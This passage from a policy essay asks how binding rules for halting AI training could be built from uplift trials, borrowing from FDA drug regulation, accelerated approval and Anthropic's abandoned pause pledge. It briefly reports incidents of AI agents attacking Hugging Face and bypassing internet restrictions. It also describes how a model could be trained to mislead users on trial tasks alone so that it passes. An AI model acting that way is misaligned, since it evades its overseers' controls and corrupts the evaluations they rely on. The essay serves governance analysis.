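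| 10% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 20% | 1 | 53% |

Good reasons to expect an effect can therefore provide much of the evidence that a second trial would. The bottom row shows a risk of small trials, which is that when power is low and few of the tested drugs work, a significant result is more likely to be false than true.

The draft guidance, published in June 2026 after both officials had left, keeps the single-trial route but requires either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial. Strong confirmatory evidence generally means well-controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease, or of similar drugs. For a trial to be highly persuasive, the FDA expects a representative group of patients, an outcome such as death or irreversible harm, little missing data and supportive results on other outcomes. The FDA may also require a stricter significance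 level than 2.5% if there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

The guidance isn't binding, and comments are due by September 22, according to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026). Legal experts quoted in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* doubted whether the agency could drop the two-trial standard altogether. In practice, the agency had already loosened that standard. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had one pivotal trial, and Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that approvals since 2017 had most often relied on one study.

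A halt rule could reasonably rely on a single trial too, since a second could take another year. If there is a second trial, the FDA considers two different trials potentially more persuasive than two identical ones, which can share the same unnoticed flaw. Different trials are harder to pool, though, because pooling assumes that both measure the same thing. A follow-up uplift trial could keep the tasks and the AI model but change the site, the graders and the recruitment method.

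### What 12 patients can show

Suppose 10% of patients recover from a disease without treatment, and a new drug raises this to 50%. Only 12 patients are available. The table compares ways of testing the drug, using exact tests.

| Design | Results that pass | Chance that the drug passes | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of six, 2.5% level | 5 recoveries against 0, or 6 against 0 or 1 | 6% | Under 0.1% |
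| Two groups of six, 5% level | Also 4 against 0, 5 against 1, 6 against 2 | 22% | Under 0.1% |
| All 12 get the drug, compared with the known 10%, 2.5% level | 5 or more recoveries | 81% | 0.4% |
| The same, but these 12 would have recovered 25% of the time anyway | 5 or more recoveries | 81% | 16% |

About 94% of the time, the ordinary standard would reject a drug that multiplies recoveries by five. A higher significance level would reject such drugs less often, and the FDA says it may accept a level above 2.5% when a disease is severe, is rare (under US law, usually affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans) or has no good treatment. The company must justify the level and agree on it with the agency beforehand. Drugs for rare diseases must still meet the substantial-evidence standard, but the agency tolerates more doubt about whether they do.

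Giving everyone the drug and comparing them with untreated patients from outside the trial helps far more. Statisticians call this an external control. It works by treating the recovery rate without the drug as known, and the bottom row shows the risk if that rate is wrong. The FDA lists six conditions under which such a comparison can support a drug:

1. Doctors know well how the disease develops without treatment.
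2. The outside patients closely resemble the treated ones.
3. Both groups receive very similar other treatments.
4. The outcome is objective and meaningful, and researchers measure it in comparable ways in both groups.
5. Observation starts at a comparable point.
6. The measured effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

Uplift trials do not meet the first condition on this list, because nobody has a reliable record of how often novices complete such laboratory work unaided. Active Site's team planned its trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed. If it had given everyone AI and compared the result with that figure, the AI group's 5.2% success rate would have made it look as if AI cut novices' success by almost three-quarters. The help that novices get from other sources also changes from year to year. A very large uplift might still be convincing, so an external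 control could support a decision to halt training. But it would be dangerous to clear a model on that basis, since overestimating unaided success makes uplift look small.

### Borrowing from other groups

The FDA sometimes lets a company rely on adult trials to show that a drug works in children, but only if the company shows that the disease, the drug's action in the body and the response to treatment are similar in both groups. In supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, FDA reviewers accepted adult data because the disease has similar causes in adults and children, although it progresses differently.

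Extrapolating AI uplift from novices to trained biologists would fail the similarity condition, because a biologist can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The method is more promising for small updates to a tested model. When a company changes only a drug's dose or form, it can often avoid another trial of effectiveness by showing that the body absorbs the new version similarly. An AI developer could likewise run quick tests without human participants after a small update, and keep the earlier verdict if the scores barely change. A new generation of models would need its own trial.

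The FDA has gone further for therapies so specific that only a handful of people could ever take them. It introduced a "plausible mechanism" pathway in November 2025 and issued draft guidance on February 23, 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). The pathway covers treatments such as genome editing that target a known genetic cause. The samples will be small, but the results must still be strong enough to exclude chance (AJMC, 2026). The agency also held a public meeting on a broader rare-disease framework in October 2026, and comments are open until December 11 (Legal 500, *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers*, 2026).

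The EMA has had a guideline on trials in small populations since 2007. In it, the agency says that no statistical methods work only for small trials, and it accepts departures from the ordinary standards only when a company cannot avoid them. The agency is now preparing a paper on Bayesian methods, and this work is expected to take up 2026 and 2027, according to DIA Global Forum's *Solving the Challenge of Limited Data*.

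The European condition weakens any argument for treating small uplift trials like rare-disease trials. A disease with 50 patients can never supply 500, however much a company spends. Uplift trials are small because laboratories and trained staff are hard to find, but there are plenty of novices. A developer that runs a trial with 30 novices therefore has no claim to the leniency that regulators show when patients are scarce, though trials with experts, who are scarcer, have a better claim.

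### Surrogate endpoints and eteplirsen

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as living longer. The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate. If a surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, the FDA can still grant accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease while it gathers better evidence.

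The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted accelerated approval to the drug eteplirsen in 2016. It treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. The main study had 12 boys, four of whom received a placebo, but only for the first 24 weeks, so judging the drug's long-term effect on walking meant comparing the boys with untreated patients elsewhere. In another small group, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16% of normal to 0.44% after 48 weeks. The FDA's reviewers thought this increase was probably too small to help, but the head of its drug centre overruled them.

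As with uplift, a large relative change can be a small absolute one. The protein level almost tripled, but it rose by only 0.28 percentage points. A rule that accepts a surrogate therefore has to specify both the direction and the size of the change that predicts a real benefit.

The small laboratory steps in the Active Site trial have the same weakness, since the AI group's lead on them did not carry over to the core tasks. Cancer drugs have a longer record of this problem. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval. In 86 of them, the first trial's main outcome was a response rate, usually the share of patients whose cancer shrank or disappeared. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed longer survival.

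### Acting first and checking later

Accelerated approval is the closest thing in drug regulation to a provisional halt, because in both an authority acts on weak evidence and commits itself to checking. Under the U.S. Code's section *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, it works in four steps:

1. The FDA finds that the drug affects a surrogate, or an early clinical outcome, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit.
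2. By the date of approval, it sets the conditions for any confirmatory trial it requires, which may include the number of patients, the protocol and a target date for completion. If it requires no trial, it must publish its reasons.
3. The company runs the trial while selling the drug.
4. The FDA either grants full approval or may withdraw the drug. Grounds for withdrawal include a trial that fails to verify the benefit and a company that fails to run it diligently.

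In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, after a trial with 463 women who had already had one premature baby. In that trial, 36% of the women who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, against 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA treated fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies. Results from the confirmatory trial, with about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. The rate of early birth was 23% with the drug and 22% without it, and the babies were no healthier. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and Makena left the market in April 2023. According to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*, withdrawing the drug took more than four times as long as the 207-day review that led to its approval.

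The control group's rate had fallen from 55% to 22% between the trials, and the company argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk. Developers could make a similar argument about an uplift trial whose novices were more or less skilled than those in the previous trial. A rule that relies on a confirmatory trial should therefore state beforehand who takes part and which control rates would make the result unusable.

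Confirmation is generally slow. Tibau and colleagues counted 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years, but these medians leave out the open cases, some of which have run longest. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, which covers cases up to August 2025, 18 of the 67 American cancer approvals still awaiting confirmation had passed their deadline. The 23 withdrawn drugs that had relied on trials without a control group stayed approved for an average of five years, and one for ten.

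Full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of this gap exists because a trial that starts earlier finishes earlier. Companies may also start trials sooner when they have more confidence in a drug. Congress responded to this pattern in December 2022 by giving the FDA authority to require that the trial be under way before accelerated approval. It also spelled out the steps for faster withdrawal: notice, a meeting, a written appeal, public comment and, if the company asks, an advisory committee.

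It is too early to tell how much difference the law has made. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that most confirmatory trials for the accelerated approvals of 2023 were at least under way, but that was already true of 81 of the 102 cancer approvals in the older data. Conti (2024), in *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*, called the new "expedited" withdrawal procedure "anything but fast".

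Whether approving cancer drugs early was worthwhile depends on a few drugs. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that 90 accelerated approvals gave older Americans 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion to the public insurer Medicare. Three approvals accounted for 68% of those years. About 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that the makers or the agency later withdrew, and fewer than half received a drug that lengthened life. A policy of provisional training halts might similarly produce many needless halts and get most of its benefit from one or two.

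### A halt modelled on accelerated approval

Suppose a government had adopted such a rule early in 2025 and accepted accuracy on biology questions as a surrogate for laboratory success. The study by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four, would have triggered a provisional halt. If the Active Site trial had been the confirmatory trial, its four successes with AI against five without it would not have confirmed the danger, and the halt would have ended.

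The procedure would have run as designed, but a trial of Active Site's size would miss most doublings of the odds, so the government could easily have lifted a justified halt. The confirmatory trial has to be much larger than the trial that triggers the halt, as Makena's was. The rule also has to say whether a halt ends when a trial fails to verify danger or only when a trial rules it out. Under drug law, failure to verify benefit is enough to withdraw an approval, because the company has the burden of proof.

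A halt rule can put the burden of proof on either side. The methods for small samples suit a rule that makes the government prove that uplift is large, because they help show that a large effect exists but do little to show that a harm is absent. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to prove a benefit may be too small to judge safety, so a company may need a larger one.

After an accelerated approval, a drug company has little reason to hurry the follow-up trial, because it earns money while the question remains open. A developer under a provisional halt loses money every day and will want the trial finished. This advantage of halts disappears if the provisional measure is continued training with extra safeguards, because the developer then profits from delay too. In that case, it would make sense to borrow from drug regulation the requirement that the follow-up trial be under way before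 training continues.

Cost should not be an obstacle to uplift trials. Prasad and Makary put the cost of one pivotal drug trial at $30 million to $150 million, which the company pays for the chance to sell the drug. Even the low end is about twice the estimated cost of an uplift trial large enough to rule out a doubling. Making AI developers pay for uplift trials would be reasonable, provided that someone else runs them.

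A drug stays the same during its confirmatory trial, but developers keep replacing their AI models. If training continues, a confirmatory trial that takes three years will have tested a model that hardly anyone still uses. A halt would partly solve this, because the developers it covers would stop producing successors. But their existing models could still become more useful as people built better tools around them.

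A drug trial can also wait and count deaths, but an uplift trial cannot measure the feared harm, which is an attack. Nobody can test whether novices who complete harmless laboratory tasks would go on to cause one, so even the best uplift trial measures a surrogate that researchers can never validate as they would one for a drug. The FDA's Animal Rule is a precedent for this situation. It lets a company use animal studies to prove that a treatment works when exposing people on purpose would be unethical, as with biological or chemical weapons. The agency normally wants to see the effect in more than one species. A halt rule could similarly require uplift on more than one stand-in task before treating the danger as established.

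The hardest part of drug regulation to copy for AI is the authority to enforce the result. The FDA can keep a drug off the American market, whoever makes it, but a company needs no licence to start training an AI model, and a halt in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

Even a single authority with clear powers can be unpredictable. Under its previous leaders, the FDA insisted that uniQure run a new trial with sham surgery as the control before it would consider the company's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* reports that new leaders decided the existing data, which relied on external controls, were sufficient for a review. In July 2026, an advisory panel voted 9 to 3 against a cell therapy from Capricor. According to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal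 FDA’s return to reliability*, the company and the agency could not agree at the meeting on which analysis plan or endpoint to use. Karim Mikhail, who now runs the FDA centre responsible for both products, has said of rare diseases, "If you have a lot of flexibility, it's difficult to be predictable." A government that wanted developers to accept a halt would also find it difficult to be both flexible and predictable, with far more money at stake.

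## Writing the rule in advance and making it binding

A government that wants its halts to be predictable has to settle more than a significance level or a value of K before the trial starts. Choices that seem minor can reverse the verdict, as several examples from the Active Site trial show.

### Choices that could have changed the verdict

Suppose a rule required a halt if AI significantly improved success at cell culture at the 5% level. Training would continue if the analysis included all 153 participants (P = 0.059) and stop if it included only the 128 with good attendance (P = 0.025).

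A halt rule should count everyone in the group they were assigned to and use the second figure, the result for attenders, only as supporting evidence, as the team had planned. The attenders do resemble a determined weapon-maker more closely, since such a person would not drop out after a week. But attendance comes after assignment, and access to AI may affect who stays. If AI kept struggling participants in the trial who would otherwise have left, the two sets of attenders would no longer be comparable, even though 64 people stayed in each group. The rule should also have a three-member committee, blind to the groups, decide who counts as an attender, as Hong and colleagues did.

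After the trial ended, but before anyone learned who had been in which group, the team also lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original level. Participants had received too little material to make the original level realistic, so the team based the new one on what its own staff could achieve.

The team did not know which participants were in which group, so it could not have picked a threshold that favoured one group. That is enough protection when a study is only meant to find out whether AI helps. A halt rule needs more, because someone who knows only the total number of successes can still predict how a change will affect the verdict. If the margin is in percentage points, a harder threshold helps the developer, because two groups differ little when nearly everyone fails. If the margin is a ratio, an easier threshold helps the developer, because more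 successes narrow the interval. A halt rule should allow a blinded correction only if a body independent of the developer makes it to fix a documented fault and publishes the verdict under both thresholds. A pilot in which staff attempted the tasks with the participants' materials would probably have caught the fault in the original threshold in time.

The team also registered its full analysis plan late, after participants had started but before unblinding. It had registered only an outline before they began. A halt rule should not allow this, because staff who watch novices struggle for weeks can guess roughly how many will succeed, and that may be enough to favour one test over another. The late switch from a z-test to Fisher's exact test was sound, but it raised the number of AI-group successes needed for a halt from 12 to 13. A rule can avoid such a switch by naming the test for each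 range of successes.

### Stating the question exactly

Many of these disputes disappear once the rule includes an estimand, an exact description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. Under the international drug trial guidance that Hong and colleagues followed, an estimand has five parts: the population, the treatments being compared, the outcome, the handling of events after assignment (such as participants dropping out), and the measure that summarises the comparison.

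The trial's primary estimand was the difference between the groups in the share of people who completed all three core tasks, whatever happened to them after assignment. For time to success, the estimand was how long people would have taken if nobody had left. A rule that referred only to "the trial's result" would leave unclear which estimand applied, and whether to use the registered difference or the published headline ratio.

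The estimand is only one of the things to fix in advance. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people and interviewed 16 researchers about what goes wrong in uplift studies. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so their accounts probably apply more to academic trials than to in-house ones. The table combines these accounts with the Active Site choices and the earlier calculations.

| What the rule must fix | What can happen if it stays open |
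|---|---|
| Population | Researchers recruit whoever they can afford. One studied legal work with law students because lawyers cost too much. |
| Comparison group | Control groups range from basic web search to help from human experts, so "uplift" changes its meaning. |
| Model version and safeguards | One team found the same model refusing more requests than before and could not get the earlier version back. |
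| Endpoint | A trial of one route to harm leaves the other routes untested. |
| Analysis set | The cell-culture result is significant or not, depending on who counts. |
| Missing data | Counting dropouts as failures shrinks a difference in percentage points. |
| Margin | A developer can choose one that the data will pass. |
| Prior | The probability of a doubling is 18% under one defensible prior and 0.7% under another. |
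| Loss ratio (K) | The same probability justifies both a halt and no halt. |
| Several endpoints | Five independent tests at the 5% level give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. |
| Default if the trial fails or is late | Whoever benefits from the default can cause the failure or delay. |

Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, because each one measured a distinct skill. That is reasonable in a study that describes what AI does, but it would be a mistake in a rule that halts training whenever any outcome is significant.

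The model version needs particular care in a trial that lasts for weeks. Participants in the Active Site trial received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. Because everyone in the AI group received them at the same time, the comparison between groups stayed fair. But the trial measured the effect of access to whatever models three companies offered that summer, and a halt rule has to apply to a particular model. People interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that companies guarantee an unchanged model version for the length of a study.

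One interviewee also said that people confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do with it after a few more years of practice. A trial measures the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second. A rule can narrow this gap by requiring more training than the four hours participants received in the Active Site trial, or allow for it by setting a stricter margin.

Some problems remain even if the rule covers everything in the table. Participants know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect their effort. Control participants can cheat, and bonuses for success make the trial more realistic but also make cheating more tempting. One remedy from the interviews is an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A halt rule could state how much admitted cheating makes a trial invalid.

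### What "binding" can mean

A rule can be binding because its result takes effect automatically, because nobody can amend it once the data have been collected, or because someone outside the company can enforce it. A company policy might have only the first of these properties.

Clinical trials show how error rates depend on whether a stopping rule is binding or advisory. Many trials include a futility boundary, which stops the trial early if the drug looks unlikely to succeed. Suppose a trial has two analyses, uses O'Brien-Fleming boundaries, and must stop halfway if the estimated benefit is less than one standard error. This rules out some useless drugs that would have passed through late luck, so the designers can lower the final threshold from 1.98 to about 1.87 standard errors and still keep the false-positive rate at 2.5%. But if the company ignores the boundary and carries on, the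 rate rises to about 3.2%. If the boundary is advisory, the designers assume that the company may ignore it and keep the final threshold at 1.98, so the rate stays within 2.5% whether or not the company stops.

If officials are likely to override some of a halting rule's decisions, the rule's published error rates should account for those overrides.

Many large drug trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent clinicians and statisticians who see the results for each treatment arm while the company does not. The committee usually treats statistical stopping boundaries as guidance and also considers side effects, other outcomes and news from other trials. It then recommends stopping or continuing, and the company decides.

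This arrangement depends on the company having reasons to listen. A drug company that ignored a warning of harm would face patients, ethics boards and eventually a regulator that could refuse the drug. An AI developer that ignored an advisory committee's call for a halt would keep its competitive position, and in most countries no regulator could block its model. The separation between the people who see the data first and the people who profit from the verdict is worth copying, but a halt rule would need to give the committee's verdict more force than it has in medicine.

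### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-documented attempt by a company to bind itself. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched capability levels to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

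The link between evidence and action weakened well before Anthropic dropped the pledge. In a history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in others it omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. These are real drawbacks of prespecification, but from then on, no particular test result obliged the company to do anything.

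Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Firstpost, the company confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause training or delay releases when capability outran safety measures. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

1. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, probably Active Site's, but the results were ambiguous and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
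2. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
3. Some safeguards required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. One executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

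The argument from ambiguity is weaker than the argument from competition. Developers can write a default in advance for ambiguous results. Anthropic already had one for safeguards, as its treatment of Claude Opus 4 showed, and could have written one for training too. The argument from competition is harder to answer, because a halt by one company prevents little harm if its rivals soon train equally capable models. That is a reason to bind several developers together, but whether a rule for all of them would work is still an open question.

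People disagreed about whether the pledge had ever been binding. The LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a concession that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression. One participant replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said so more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make commitments if Anthropic could not.

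Anthropic's current policy still says it will delay training and release as needed in two cases. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic cannot yet. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so a biological uplift trial result alone would not trigger either delay, however bad it was. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause for any other reason.

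Anthropic can also change the rule quickly. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Because Anthropic can rewrite the rule after a trial result comes in and before the verdict, the rule is not binding in any strong sense.

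### What triggered the pauses of 2026

Later that year, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had raised the standard it required before training and then waited until it could meet it. It set and applied that standard in the same period, at its own discretion, rather than fixing a threshold in advance.

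OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents. It suspended some training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

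An earlier pause by OpenAI came closest to using a threshold set in advance. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. This resembles a rule that presumes danger, although it concerned cyberattacks and covered only some of the work. None of these pauses followed an uplift trial.

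### If-then commitments and conditional treaties

Holden Karnofsky described the general form of such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place, and it delays release or development if they are not ready. One of his examples is a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, a capability close to the one the Active Site trial tried to measure.

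Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) extend the idea to states in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Their proposed treaty would set a computing power threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His proposals for legislation, as Mathur summarises them, include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would let regulators block training as well as release if they judged the risk unacceptable.

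| Proposal | What triggers a halt or delay | How far it specifies the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | A dangerous capability without matching safeguards | It describes the capability in words and leaves the test to evaluators. |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Audits that find unacceptable risk | A number decides which models need an audit, but not which finding stops them. |
| Anthropic's version 3.4 | A clear lead, or rivals with strong safety measures | It asks for "strong evidence" and a "strong argument", without naming a test. |
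| Amodei | A regulator's judgement that the risk is unacceptable | It requires tests but sets no pass mark. |

A regulator who received a result of four successes against five would find no instruction in any of these proposals. The vagueness is partly deliberate, because proposals meant to cover every danger cannot contain a trial protocol for each one. A treaty could leave the detail to a technical annex, as long as the parties agreed on the annex before the first trial. Otherwise, they would negotiate the margin and the prior after seeing the data, when each would know which values suited it.

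### Rule or discretion

The main argument for a fixed rule is that it protects against motivated reasoning. Every trial has flaws, and people who dislike a result look harder for them. After an unwelcome result, a developer could point out that the tasks were unrealistic or that a few control participants were unlucky. Each complaint might be correct, but nobody would have raised it if the trial had cleared the model. A rule written in advance forces both sides to name the flaws that matter before they know which side those flaws will help. Forecasts registered in advance can also protect against motivated reasoning. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, calls them a very useful reference point, and the ones Parry and colleagues collected stop anyone from claiming to have expected the null result all along.

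Fixed rules handle unforeseen evidence badly. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis traced many failures at cloning to bad advice that newer models are less likely to give. That finding bears directly on whether to train more capable models, but hardly anyone writing a rule in 2025 would have thought to include such evidence. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with complementary designs, which is hard to reconcile with a formula applied to a single study.

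Developers can also game a fixed rule. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to refuse or mislead users on those tasks alone, and the trial would then show little uplift even though the model still helped with similar work. The organisers can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret until the trial starts and depositing a sealed copy beforehand, so that nobody can alter them later. Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution when assigning participants. Their independent statistician drew random numbers from a public source at times registered in advance, so nobody could pick a convenient assignment.

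A limited override can deal with unforeseen evidence, but only if the people using it are much better than chance at telling false halts from justified ones. Suppose a panel lifts 60% of false halts but also 10% of justified ones. With K at 9, lifting a justified halt does nine times as much harm as lifting a false one does good. The override then reduces expected losses only if the probability of danger, given that the rule has ordered a halt, is below 40%. An override should therefore apply only to borderline halts.

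If the panel must publish its reasons, outsiders can check them, and a bad reason is harder to reuse. Publication does not make the panel independent, however. If developers choose or pay its members, the override restores the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration. It shows how many decisions a usable rule contains, and other numbers could be just as reasonable.

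1. **Trial and population.** A public institute runs the trial and developers pay for it. It randomly assigns 1,240 adults with at most two weeks of laboratory experience to two equal groups, after 40 hours of training in using AI.
2. **Comparison group.** The control group has the internet and the AI tools of a fixed date, which the institute preserves.
3. **Model.** The other group also has the most capable model available on the starting date, in a frozen version with its safety classifiers off. No newer model enters the trial.
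4. **Endpoint.** Success means completing every core task within eight weeks, as judged by graders who do not know the groups. The institute publishes other outcomes, but they can lead only to another trial.
5. **Analysis.** Everyone counts in the group they were assigned to, and people who leave count as failures.
6. **Verdict.** The institute calculates the probability that the model at least doubles the success rate, using a flat prior on the logarithm of the risk ratio. Below 1% (K = 99), training continues as before. From 1% to 10%, it continues with stricter safeguards, and a second trial starts within three months. Above 10% (K = 9), training halts.
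7. **Scope.** A halt covers every developer under the agreement and any model trained with more computing power than the one tested. The regulator enforces it. It ends after 12 months, or earlier if a new trial clears the model, and the regulator can renew it once.
8. **Failure and delay.** The trial is invalid if fewer than 15 people in the control group succeed, or if more than 5% of that group admit to using forbidden AI. Stricter safeguards then apply until a new trial reports. If a developer causes a trial to miss its deadline, training halts until the trial reports.
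9. **Amendments.** Once the first participant starts, only the institute can change the rule, only while it does not know the results by group, and only to correct a fault it can document. It publishes the verdict with and without the change.
10. **Override.** A panel of seven people with no financial ties to developers can lift a halt by five votes if the probability in clause 6 was below 40%. With the same majority, it can order a halt for 90 days on evidence that the trial could not have captured. It publishes its reasons within a week and cannot act twice on the same evidence.

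The next table gives the operating characteristics of clause 6, assuming that 5% of the control group succeed and that nobody uses the override. The calculation uses normal approximations.

| True risk ratio | Training continues as before | Stricter safeguards and a second trial | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 4 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

If AI does not change the success rate (a ratio of 1), the rule wrongly orders a halt 7% of the time. If AI doubles the success rate (a ratio of 2), the rule fails to order a halt 10% of the time, though in nine out of ten of those misses it still requires stricter safeguards. Between these ratios, the rule is cautious by design. If AI raised the success rate by half, which the rule treats as tolerable, the rule would still order a halt about half the time.

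If the panel used its override to lift 60% of the false halts and 10% of the justified halts that were open to override, the false-halt rate would fall from 7% to about 3%, and the chance of a halt at a true doubling would fall from 90% to 87%.

How often the rule halts training by mistake depends mostly on the trial's size. With only 77 people per group and the success rate seen in Active Site's control group, the thresholds in clause 6 would trigger a halt more than half the time even if AI made no difference. The Active Site trial would be invalid under clause 8, because only five people in its control group succeeded. Without that clause, the trial's 6% probability of a doubling would have led to stricter safeguards and a second trial.

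The rule also depends on guessing the control group's success rate correctly. If the rate were 2% instead of 5%, about three-quarters of trials would fall short of the 15 successes that clause 8 requires, and the default verdict would apply. The institute would need to run a pilot large enough to estimate that rate before setting the number of participants in clause 1.
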